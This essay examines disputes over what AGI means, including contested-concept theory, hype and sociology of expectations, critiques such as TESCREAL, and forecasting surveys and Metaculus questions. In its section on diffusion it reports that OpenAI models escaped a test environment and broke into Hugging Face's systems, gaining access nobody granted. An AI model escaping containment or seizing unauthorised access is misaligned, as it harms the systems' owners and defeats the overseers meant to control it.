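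If people disagreed only because they had different tasks in mind, they could settle the argument by listing the tasks. In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a kind of disagreement that is harder to resolve. He imagined a championship that goes to the side that plays best, rather than the side with the most wins. Each side has its own style, and its supporters think good play means playing in that style. A referee can't settle the dispute, because the supporters disagree about what the referee should judge. They also won't give up the title, because it is worth having. Gallie called concepts disputed in this way "essentially contested concepts", and his examples included art and democracy.

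*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds several of Gallie's features in AGI. Calling something intelligent praises it. Intelligence has several parts, which people weigh differently, and new cases can change what they think it includes. People who define AGI differently know that the term is disputed and use the dispute to their advantage. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, especially the condition that all sides recognise some original example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, although the first definition of AGI, Gubrud's, didn't require a machine to be modelled on the human brain.

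Even if the fit is only partial, better evidence about machines may not end the dispute. Something like this happened in 2023, when researchers at Microsoft claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Their critics largely agreed with them about what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted.

Unlike Gallie's championship, the title of AGI is sometimes a burden. A company may want investors to believe that it has built AGI, but want a regulator who is drafting a ban to believe that it hasn't. It can therefore have good reasons to argue for a loose definition with investors and a strict one with the regulator.

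### Effects that follow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the lack of a finish line matters less than people think. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. Once the bomb had exploded, nobody could doubt that it worked, and it soon helped to end a war. They expect that people won't be able to observe the moment when AGI arrives, and that its arrival will have no immediate effect on the economy.

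The reason for this view is diffusion, the slow spread of a technology through firms and households. Before a model's abilities can raise output, someone has to build a product around them. Firms then have to reorganise their work and train their staff, and legislators may have to change the rules. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 per cent, and it was remarkable because it lasted so long. At 2.5 per cent a year, an economy becomes 3.4 times as large in fifty years, but hardly anyone would notice the difference in the first two years.

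Narayanan and Kapoor also think that OpenAI's economic definition describes the state of the world rather than a machine. A model might know more medicine than any human researcher and still be unable to do a medical researcher's job, because nobody is going to let it run large experiments on people by itself. A laboratory could not discover this by testing the model. On their view, people can judge whether a system was AGI only in retrospect, after seeing what others have done with it. Brockman came close to agreeing when he said that people might look back in a couple of years and pick Astra.

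Altman has said that AGI may already have "whooshed by" with surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict such a small effect, but we would also expect it if AGI had not arrived. The slow spread of a few earlier technologies doesn't show that AI must take as long. Astra works directly inside ordinary software, so an office might adopt it with fewer changes than a factory needed to adopt electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor seem too confident in seeing "no reason to expect" that AI will spread faster than it has so far.

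Their argument is weaker for dangers than for growth. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do, and they think people can withhold power however capable systems become. But in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gaining access nobody had given them. A cyberattack also does damage the first time it works, whereas growth takes longer because firms have to retrain their staff.

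So the date a capability arrives can matter a great deal. But the capability in this case was skill at breaking into computers, and people could see the danger without deciding whether the models were AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about AI that improves itself. They admit they could be wrong to doubt it, and they want early warning systems for it. But they think a machine could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or could improve itself while still being far from AGI, so a definition of AGI would not give a reliable warning.

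### How a promised future works

People have committed a lot to AGI, even if nobody can say where the goal is. Sociologists have studied this pattern in other technologies. Harro van Lente's 1993 thesis traced how engineers' promises about the future turn into obligations, and in 2006 he, Mads Borup, Nik Brown and Kornelia Konrad surveyed the research on technological expectations. Their central idea is that expectations change what people do now. For example, if enough firms expect a new kind of chip, they will design products for it, which makes the chip more likely to succeed.

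The process, simplified, starts with a promise broad enough to interest almost anyone. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that AGI would benefit "all of humanity". DeepMind's Demis Hassabis compared AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire in a July 2026 essay, quoted by thezvi in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. He suggested that its impact might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed, and mentioned faster drug discovery, clean energy and new materials.

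A promise this broad attracts people who want different things from it. On 21 January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Trump spoke about American jobs, and Larry Ellison of Oracle about cancer vaccines. *The Myth of AGI*, by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in Tech Policy Press, quotes Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank was to provide much of the money, already looking beyond AGI to superintelligence. They could all support the same data centres without agreeing on what would run in them. A precise definition might have made this harder, because at least one of them would have learned that the project was about something else.

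The allies then commit money and careers. In May 2019, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money. He said it had told investors it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. Brian Merchant cites this interview at the start of AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report on how AI companies hope to make money. Merchant calls AGI a "lodestar" for these companies, and notes that the value of Nvidia, which supplies their chips, rose from $418 billion in 2022 to more than $3 trillion in 2024. Nvidia's rise is weaker evidence than the interview, because the company was selling real chips at a large profit and many of its customers had uses for them that didn't depend on AGI.

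Careers are harder to count, but Sun gives an example in *agi (disambiguation)* on jasmi.news. A friend of hers came to San Francisco to decide whether to leave his finance job for a leading AI company. He wondered aloud whether AI would be revolutionary or just a normal technology like phones. Someone who makes that switch then has a personal reason to hope AI will be revolutionary. Hassabis writes that he has spent his whole life working on AGI.

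After that, people come under pressure to sustain the promise. Those who doubt it may join in anyway, because a rival might turn out to be right. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls this a "veneer of inevitability", the idea that if one company doesn't achieve AGI, another will. If the promise becomes awkward, the people making it can rename it. Altman was already turning towards superintelligence in January 2025. By late August, Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that talk of AGI had gone out of fashion, though Brockman revived it a year later.

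Narayanan and Kapoor had more or less predicted Brockman's announcement. They wrote in 2025 that AI companies had "enormous incentives" to declare some near-future system to be AGI, since part of their market value might rest on having promised it. But this doesn't prove that Brockman acted on those incentives. Astra is a very capable model, and he may simply have been impressed by it.

The sociologists' account fits the early history of AGI well, but its last step is suspiciously easy to confirm. If keeping the promise and renaming it both count as confirmation, a company could hardly refute the theory except by giving up. The theory would look wrong if OpenAI's investors had shown no interest in any grand goal and had stayed only for the income from ChatGPT. OpenAI now has a large business, so some of them probably do have ordinary reasons to stay. The promise better explains why they invested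 in 2019, when OpenAI had almost nothing else to offer them.

### Holding people to a goal they cannot miss

The obvious objection is that nobody can fail to reach a goal with no finish line. Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, a Swiss report on the Astra launch, points out that as long as AGI is a feeling, nobody can refute it. Tech Trenches complains that OpenAI has replaced a testable claim with a "mood". Hanna and Bender think the vagueness helps executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in private investment and public spending.

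Some people in Washington have called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the officials running one could not know when they had succeeded or how much more to spend. An official could defend any budget by saying that the country was getting closer to AGI.

Defenders of the direction view can answer that the targets along the way can be specific. OpenAI has a five-level scale, from chatbots to systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that the levels were meant to give "more specific grounding" than the question of whether something is AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. But he also said that some people would call each of the five levels AGI, so the scale has some of the same ambiguity as the term.

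In the same conversation he gave a better example. He said the organisers of the original ARC-AGI puzzles had set 85 per cent as a pass, and OpenAI's new system had scored 87.5 per cent. If the system had missed that target, everyone would have known. But an intermediate target is only useful if people remember that it is intermediate, and the report was headlined "Passes AGI Threshold", although Chollet and his colleagues say that no score on their puzzles proves a system is AGI.

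The Astra launch lets us compare the two kinds of goal directly. OpenAI's safety rules include a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests when it realised that Astra might reach this level, and then restricted the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Two days after Axios reported those restrictions, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, but his statement did not change anyone's access.

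However, OpenAI wrote the cyber threshold itself and decided when Astra had crossed it. Outsiders had little power to object. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review of the model was voluntary and that Europe has no check before release. Hassabis, who has worked towards AGI for his whole career, has proposed a standards body within the US government that doesn't need a definition of AGI. It would cover any company whose models reach certain technical benchmarks, with regular updates to the evaluations.

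Targets for danger also can't show whether a company is delivering the benefits it promised. Altman made one claim in 2025 that could help. He said the rate of progress of the previous five years should continue for at least five more. People could check this in 2030, provided they choose a measure of progress beforehand so that no one can pick whichever looks best at the time.

The chip industry has worked this way for decades. Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip will double about every two years, also has no finish line. Sociologists often cite it as a promise that came true partly because firms worked hard to keep up with it. Chip makers turned it into roadmaps with dates. Intel planned to have its 10-nanometre chips ready by about 2016 but did not ship them in large numbers until 2019, and its customers knew they were late.

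## The view that the term misleads and should be dropped as a goal

Some critics want researchers to stop aiming at AGI, even if they set dated targets along the way. These critics claim that the concept is incoherent, that the goal harms research, and that talk of AGI serves the interests of those who promote it. People often treat these claims as one, but any of them could be true without the others. Alchemists, for example, had a clear goal, which was to turn lead into gold. Their search probably helped chemistry by producing useful equipment and techniques, but it also let some of them live off royal patrons for years.

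### Incoherent or only ambiguous?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta, argues that human intelligence is specialised. If so, "general" is the wrong word for a machine that matches it. In one example, he imagines rerouting the fibres of the optic nerve at random, so that neighbouring points in a scene no longer arrive next to each other in the brain. The brain would still receive the same information, but LeCun doubts that it could learn to see as well as before. Human vision relies on a particular layout, and people don't notice this because the layout never changes.

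A counting argument also shows that people can learn only rules that have some pattern to them. A panel of 60 on-off switches has about a billion billion possible settings. To learn an arbitrary rule that assigns yes or no to each setting, someone would have to memorise a billion billion separate answers. The brain has at most a thousandth as many connections.

This shows that nothing is totally general, which Goertzel accepted when he popularised the name. The usual reply is that generality is a matter of degree. An "all-terrain vehicle" can't cross an ocean, but the name makes sense because it crosses more kinds of ground than a sports car does. The reply works best when one system can do everything another can and more. If one vehicle handles sand and the other handles snow, someone has to decide how much each matters before calling either more general.

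LeCun's argument therefore defeats only definitions that require total generality, and few do. Most of the trouble with "AGI" is ambiguity: the leading definitions measure different things, though each could be coherent on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says that three of them measure "three quantities".

Mitchell (2024) objects to the idea of intelligence behind much talk of AGI. She writes that people in AI often picture intelligence as an individual agent optimising for a reward. Engineers train AlphaGo to win at Go, for example, and GPT-4 to predict the next word. On this view, a machine could optimise its own software and become smarter without limit. It might also pursue a badly chosen goal to the end, as in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paper clips.

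According to Mitchell, most cognitive scientists see intelligence as a mixture of general and specialised abilities, mostly adapted to one evolutionary niche, rather than a quantity that can be raised or lowered on a single scale. Human intelligence depends on having a body and emotions, and on learning from other people. People's goals develop from their needs and culture. Greater intelligence gives people more insight into what others intend, so a highly intelligent system should realise that nobody wanted it to destroy the Earth to make paper clips.

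Her last point is weaker than the rest because someone can understand a wish without sharing it, as a con artist does with his victims. She also doubts that a machine could easily raise its own intelligence, since people can't easily re-engineer their brains. But programmers can copy a model, change it and test the result, which people can't do with a brain.

Mitchell leaves the question open rather than concluding that AGI is incoherent, and she calls for a science of intelligence based on general principles. Her contrast leaves out some AGI researchers, such as Pei Wang, who defines intelligence in terms of adaptation rather than reward. Two days after Mitchell's article, Xu (2024), a doctoral student at Wang's university, Temple, replied in *Response to “Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence”*. Xu thought the article reflected how most people now understand AGI but found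 many of its views debatable.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) is harsher, calling human "intelligence" an ill-defined concept based on race science and on the idea that one number can represent a person's abilities. This is a fair challenge to Goertzel and Wang, who both cite the g factor as an inspiration for the name. It has less force against Gubrud and Nilsson, whose definitions depend on whether machines can do people's jobs and don't need an IQ score.

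### Six traps for a research field

Even a coherent concept can make a bad goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is a bad "north-star goal", a single aim that guides a whole field. They describe six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals, and claim that talk of AGI makes each one worse. They don't claim AGI created the traps, so we can ask whether another broad goal would worsen each one just as much.

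An **illusion of consensus** arises when people use a shared term as if they agreed on what it meant. The paper gives the example of the many news stories, research papers and company materials that repeat claims about AGI without examining them. Any broad goal can have this effect. Two ministers can both support "sustainability" while one plans to close a coal mine and the other plans to keep it open and plant trees around it. The paper doesn't object to disagreement itself. It cites the view that disputes over the meaning of "privacy" are useful because they let the concept adapt to new technology.

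**Supercharging Bad Science.** Vague goals lead to claims that nobody can test properly. For example, researchers took a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". If they had said beforehand what a model without imagination would get wrong, the experiment might have counted against their claim. The paper also criticizes researchers for exploring their data freely and then presenting what they find as if they had set out to confirm it. Much of machine learning has these problems, and a goal named after a human faculty, such as "intelligence", makes them worse.

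Researchers fall into the trap of **presuming value-neutrality** when they treat a goal as purely technical although it also involves moral or political choices. The example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence with health, since calling someone healthy or intelligent implies a view about which conditions or abilities are desirable. Legg and Hutter could answer that an engineer can measure the force of an explosive without recommending it. That defends the measurement well, but a field that adopts a high score as its goal is treating that score as desirable. This trap comes mainly from the word "intelligence", so it applies to AGI more than to most broad goals.

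In a **goal lottery**, luck or incentives, rather than merit, decide which goals a field adopts. The paper's examples include OpenAI's economic definition and the race for top benchmark scores, which bring money and reputation even when they poorly predict how a model will perform in use. The paper raises the same concern about the ARC puzzles, although Chollet meant them to encourage new approaches. Any goal that attracts money carries this risk. The paper's historical example predates the term AGI. For decades, most of the field neglected the neural networks behind today's AI, while industry bet on programs built from hand-written rules.

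Developers take on **generality debt** when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. It resembles "technical debt", programmers' term for a shortcut that they will have to fix later. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality", including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts, and success on tasks it has not seen before. A team could improve one of these and make another worse. This trap is the one most specific to AGI, because generality is in the name. Still, leaving a tool's purpose open can be worthwhile. The first makers of spreadsheets, for example, didn't have to know whether customers would use them for payrolls or for football leagues.

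The paper's example of Generality Debt comes from Timnit Gebru, founder of the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They point out that engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, which a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment" does not have. They argue in the abstract of their 2024 paper, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has also said that AGI is too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically", according to AI Now Institute's *DeepMind’s 145-page paper on AGI safety may not convince skeptics*.

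Gebru and Torres are right that AGI in the abstract is undefined, but a particular model can be tested, as OpenAI could test Astra for its skill at breaking into computers. Such tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of in advance. Nobody can state the equivalent of a lift's maximum load for a model that millions of people use for whatever they like. Jaiswal (2025) reports in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres would rather researchers built systems with a well-defined scope.

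**Normalized Exclusion.** The field shuts out people who could improve its goals. The paper's best-known example is image-recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas, reported in 2015. That software was narrow AI, so the problem isn't unique to AGI, but pursuing AGI adds to it. Developers who expect to replace experts in every field have less reason to consult them, and pursuing AGI through sheer scale takes more computing power than even top universities can afford.

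Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give examples to support their claim that AGI "aggravates" these problems, but they don't test it with a comparison. Someone could take 100 papers that present their work as progress towards AGI and 100 similar papers that don't, and count how many in each group define what they measure. Without such a comparison, it's hard to say how much of the harm would disappear if researchers dropped the term.

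### What they would put in its place

The paper recommends that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them, and let more people help choose them. A vague goal allows "conceptual arbitrage", the paper's term for developers building what suits them while outsiders assume the system does something else. "Progress towards AGI in medicine" invites this problem, which a specific goal such as "halve the number of fractures our hospital misses on X-rays" would avoid. Pursuing many goals could mean dividing computing power more evenly among different approaches. Users, experts from other fields, people affected by the technology, and the workers who label training data should all help choose the goals.

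Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at the health-care company Lirio, told MIT Technology Review that putting so many resources into AGI, which he called "something nebulous," was a huge missed opportunity when there were real problems to solve. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, partly agreed, though he thinks AGI may be only about five years away and fears that superhuman AI will kill everyone. So people can expect AGI and still think it is a bad goal. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worries that claims of imminent AGI hide what AI is already doing to society.

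Specific goals also have a drawback, because they can leave out useful abilities. Language models now do many small jobs that nobody would have thought to list as research goals, such as turning a landlord's letter into plain English. The paper makes a good case against letting AGI dominate the field, but its recommendation to pursue many goals also supports letting some people work on AGI. In the early 2000s, Goertzel's group was the kind of unfashionable minority that a diverse field should tolerate.

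Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They say *Levels of AGI* arguably reduces the Illusion of Consensus, and they admit they can't rule out further improvements. But they think AGI appeals to people as a goal mostly because people want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many. They also expect "intelligence" and "generality" to attract hype no matter how carefully anyone defines them.

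If the field must have one overarching goal, the paper suggests "the support and benefit of human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI's Charter already makes much the same promise. The paper answers that established methods exist for finding out whether a technology meets people's needs. This is true of a single product. A hospital, for example, can check whether patients recover sooner. But no trial can determine how a whole field should weigh benefits to patients against harm to workers who lose their jobs.

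### Deep hype

The claim that AGI talk serves particular interests needs a different kind of evidence. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* why the promise of AGI has lasted so long. Ordinary hype is brief. Investors rush in because they fear an opportunity is about to close, and disappointment often follows. With deep hype, the promise is that civilisation will be transformed at some unspecified time, so nobody can check it now.

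The account builds on the sociology of expectations but gives uncertainty a larger role. People don't know what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will come or how it will make money. They are also unsure how it would affect government, the economy, the balance of power between countries, ethics and human survival. Companies and scientists fill these gaps with what the paper calls "sociotechnical fictions", stories about machines that don't exist yet. They tell these stories in blog posts and technical documents, which make them look like established knowledge. The stories attract venture capitalists, who look for companies that might grow enormously. Their money makes the stories more believable, which attracts more money.

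A vague promise can survive failure. Supporters of AGI can change its purpose or its date, whereas a promise about insulin, which has a narrow purpose, would be hard to rescue if the drug didn't work. Warnings about AGI can also help sustain the promise. Belsunces Gonçalves points to Worldcoin, another of Sam Altman's ventures, which offers identity and financial services for an age of AI. Altman would thus be selling a remedy for problems that his other company might cause.

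The paper's evidence is public statements and documents from prominent people in AGI. It doesn't explain how its author chose them, beyond disclosing that ChatGPT helped find some. Such a collection can show that these statements exist, but not how common they are. The paper also gets the chronology wrong, placing the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, dated 22 March 2023, six days after a Senate hearing held on 16 May.

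The method can't show that uncertainty brought in the money, because it doesn't compare companies that promised AGI with similar companies that didn't. Belsunces Gonçalves also says that changing forecasts often reflect funding cycles, but doesn't match the dates of forecasts with those of funding rounds. Shane Legg's forecast, one of the paper's own examples, counts against this claim because it stayed the same. In 2011 he gave even odds of AGI by 2028, and he gave the same odds for the same year in an interview linked in Mitchell's 2024 article.

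A bigger problem is that the paper calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", when its feasibility is one of the main things people disagree about. If AGI is feasible, many of the same statements were forecasts, and some were good forecasts.

An anonymous executive at an AI company gave MIT Technology Review more direct evidence of a motive. The executive said AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because if it were further off, companies couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street, and if it were closer, there would be no point. This is one person's remark, but it describes a non-technical reason for choosing a date.

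### Ideological origins

Gebru and Torres trace the race to build AGI to the beliefs of the people who started it. They argue that the race grew out of a movement they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds, while longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and finds its roots in twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism.

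Part of this history is well supported. Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, reportedly introduced the investor Peter Thiel to DeepMind's founders. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI". But the ambition is older than the movement, since McCarthy and his colleagues proposed their workshop in 1955. A goal's origins also don't settle whether it is worth pursuing now. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who were eugenicists, developed much of the mathematics of correlation, which medical researchers rightly still use.

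Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres treats people with very different beliefs as followers of one ideology. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks any delay will lead to deaths. Brennan still finds the TESCREAL label somewhat useful, because the two men share assumptions that an outsider would notice, such as AI's importance to the future.

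Brennan mostly responds to Torres's other writings, so the objection may not fully apply to the joint paper. Globaia, in its guide to the paper, stresses that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views. But membership in a looser group explains less about what any one company does.

### The conspiracy comparison

In the MIT Technology Review essay *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI with belief in a conspiracy theory. He argues that both ideas are flexible enough to survive failed predictions, and that believers in both feel they have seen a truth that others miss and hope for salvation. He says that AGI is not exactly a conspiracy theory and that he isn't dismissing the field's real achievements.

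His main example of a failed prediction is GPT-5, which disappointed many enthusiasts in 2025. They moved back their dates for AGI instead of concluding that it was unattainable. He compares this with a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong.

The comparison seems unfair to the enthusiasts. The people in Arizona didn't change their belief, whereas someone who sees a weak model and then expects AGI later has responded to the evidence. It's reasonable to ask whether they moved their dates far enough, but moving them isn't a sign of conspiracy thinking. Krueger told Heaven that he had it "completely backwards", and that the real article of faith was the belief that AGI won't happen. That reply has a similar weakness, since a person can doubt a forecast without having faith in its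 opposite.

### Motives and evidence

Defenders of AGI can point out that the first people to pursue it had little to gain. Legg told MIT Technology Review that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put you on the "lunatic fringe", and people at conferences still rolled their eyes when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. This is good evidence that the founders were sincere, but little evidence about the motives of people who joined once the field attracted money. Goertzel jokes that AGI is now what your grandmother tells you to study instead of business.

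Defenders can also say that AI systems have become more general. Even people who deny that AGI has arrived can accept that a current language model does far more kinds of work than Deep Blue could. This is strong evidence against calling AGI pure fiction, but weaker evidence that the field needed AGI as its goal, because the transformer, the design behind most of these models, came from Google researchers working on translation.

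A motive for making a claim doesn't refute it. A drug company profits if its drug works, and sometimes the drug works. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* likewise says that a definition from a company that gains from a particular verdict is "not thereby false" but is less suitable as a public standard. Regulators ask for a drug's trial data without trying to work out whether the company is sincere. In the same way, people can ask OpenAI for Astra's score on the company's own test of paid work without settling whether Greg Brockman believed what he said about the AGI era.

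## What AGI forecasts show about the missing definition

When one person expects AGI in 2030 and another expects it in 2060, they may disagree about how fast machines are improving, or they may agree about that but mean different things by AGI. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which. Knowing the resolution rule helps, because it specifies what event would settle the forecast and who decides whether it has happened. "Rain tomorrow" becomes a proper forecast once both sides accept, for example, that it has rained if the gauge at the airport collects at least 0.2 millimetres by midnight. Surveys of AI researchers usually have no such rule. Respondents get a sentence describing a machine, and nobody is assigned to decide when it has arrived.

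### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks some participants about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which it defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Katja Grace and colleagues published the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Assuming that science continues undisrupted, respondents gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance by 2047 and full automation a 50 per cent chance by 2116. The 10 per cent dates were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

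These answers seem to be in the wrong order. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks such as reading scans, operating and talking to relatives. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of the surgeon's tasks. That includes fitting the tasks together, which may be hard but is also a task. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI.

In RAND's April 2026 review of AGI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues say full automation takes longer because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But "could be built" refers to what is possible, whether or not anyone has installed the machines. They also mix up two versions of HLMI. Their summary uses the "every task" version, but a later chapter explains the 69-year gap using a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from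 Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older survey with a much lower bar. Since specialists in these forecasts can confuse the targets, researchers answering a questionnaire probably can too.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The 50 per cent dates had moved to 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The gap between them has shrunk from 104 years in 2022 to 69 and then 56. The researchers still don't know why it is so large, though they think the definitions and phrasing contribute.

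The survey went to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent responded, leaving 1,580 people in the analysis. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers predate GPT-6 Astra by 21 months.

A date like 2042 also depends on how the analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers are certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030, 2035 and 2100 respectively. The average of their dates is 2055, but the average of their probabilities passes 50 per cent in 2035.

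AI Impacts also varies the form of the question, asking some people for the probability by a given year and others for the year at a given probability. Sarma and colleagues report that this framing can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. So some of the disagreement comes from how the question is framed, rather than from different views about machines or the meaning of AGI.

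The surveys do seem to reflect real changes of mind. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the latest one. This drop counts against a suspicion mentioned by Sarma and colleagues, based on limited data, that forecasters always place AGI about 15 to 25 years away.

### A checklist with an old video game in it

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, uses a list of tests instead of a one-sentence description. Its best-known question on the subject is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called the target AGI. Our World in Data (2023) reproduces the rules, under which a single unified system must be able to:

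- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a former award for chatbots
- score at least 90 per cent on a set of Winograd questions, such as what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big"
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages
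- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

A typical college-educated person is supposed to find all four easy. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it.

In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that said models had met every requirement except the Atari one. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the SAT. The rules require a single system to meet every requirement, though a newer model could presumably do what these three did.

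A forecasting question that requires every item on a list can't resolve until a system passes the last one, even if nobody cares about that item. Playing Montezuma's Revenge, for example, is unlikely to help a company sell more subscriptions. Suppose a model could already learn the game, but each year there was only a one-in-four chance that somebody would run the test properly and publish the result. The question would still have a 56 per cent chance of being open after two years and 42 per cent after three. The median resolution date would fall in the third year because so few people were interested in testing the game, even though the model could already learn it.

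*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about one of OpenAI's agents, argues that the question was "resolved in spirit" in 2020 but remained open because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers the Turing test the hardest item because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the machine fail. People disagreed about which item was keeping the question open, even though they could read the rules.

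Between July 2025 and 20 June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved almost fourteen months later, from 2 May 2027 to 23 June 2028, even though models improved a great deal in that time. This makes more sense if many forecasters were waiting for someone to test a system on the required game than if they were predicting general ability. By 26 October 2026, the median was back at 3 September 2027, with a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their predictions, and others may have thought that a system already qualified but nobody had ruled on it yet.

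Metaculus also has a harder question about the "first general AI system". Its copy on the prediction site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send images and audio and try hard to unmask the machine. The system must also answer questions in many fields, write code and assemble a model car. The standard is what some humans can do, whereas the easier question uses a typical graduate. The median in October was 8 November 2030, compared with February 2033 in June.

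The same page has a forecast of 28.1 months between a "(weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI. Added to September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast for the first general AI system. Adding medians is a crude method, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. Still, a superintelligence that arrives before a general AI is hard to make sense of unless the questions use these words differently.

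Sarma and colleagues note that a forecasting site has to narrow "AGI" to something people can check. They think this probably makes the site's forecast dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

### Predicting what a panel will say

Another way to settle a forecast is to ask people whether AGI has arrived. A Manifold market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* relied on agreement among "industry experts". One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying such experts are biased.

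The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of this problem by naming the judges in advance. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from the same group of experts, and from superforecasters, who are generalists with good records on shorter-term questions. Some questions ask what the panelists themselves will say at a later date, and a question about AGI could take the same form. For example, an expert might give an 80 per cent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 for that agreement if it happens by then.

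The 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees by 2100. Without that assumption, she gives only a 40 per cent chance of agreement by 2050, so her overall 50 per cent date is later.

A question like this measures agreement instead of capability. Suppose a machine meets the definition in 2035 but only 45 per cent of the panel accept that it does. The question stays open until enough of the others agree, even if the machine doesn't change. A panelist who thinks AGI arrived in 2023, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do, would have to forecast when more sceptical colleagues will be convinced. An impressive demonstration could also persuade the panel too early. On the other hand, an obsolete video game can't hold up the resolution, and the panel can consider evidence that nobody thought to list in advance.

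A forecast of opinion is easily confused with a forecast of the event. LEAP's first report, from November 2025, originally reported a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the experts had predicted the share of panelists who would later choose "rapid" as the best description, not the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording. Asking whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists would produce a probability, but only of their agreement.

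### What is left when the definition is fixed

| Forecast | What has to happen | Who decides | 50% date |
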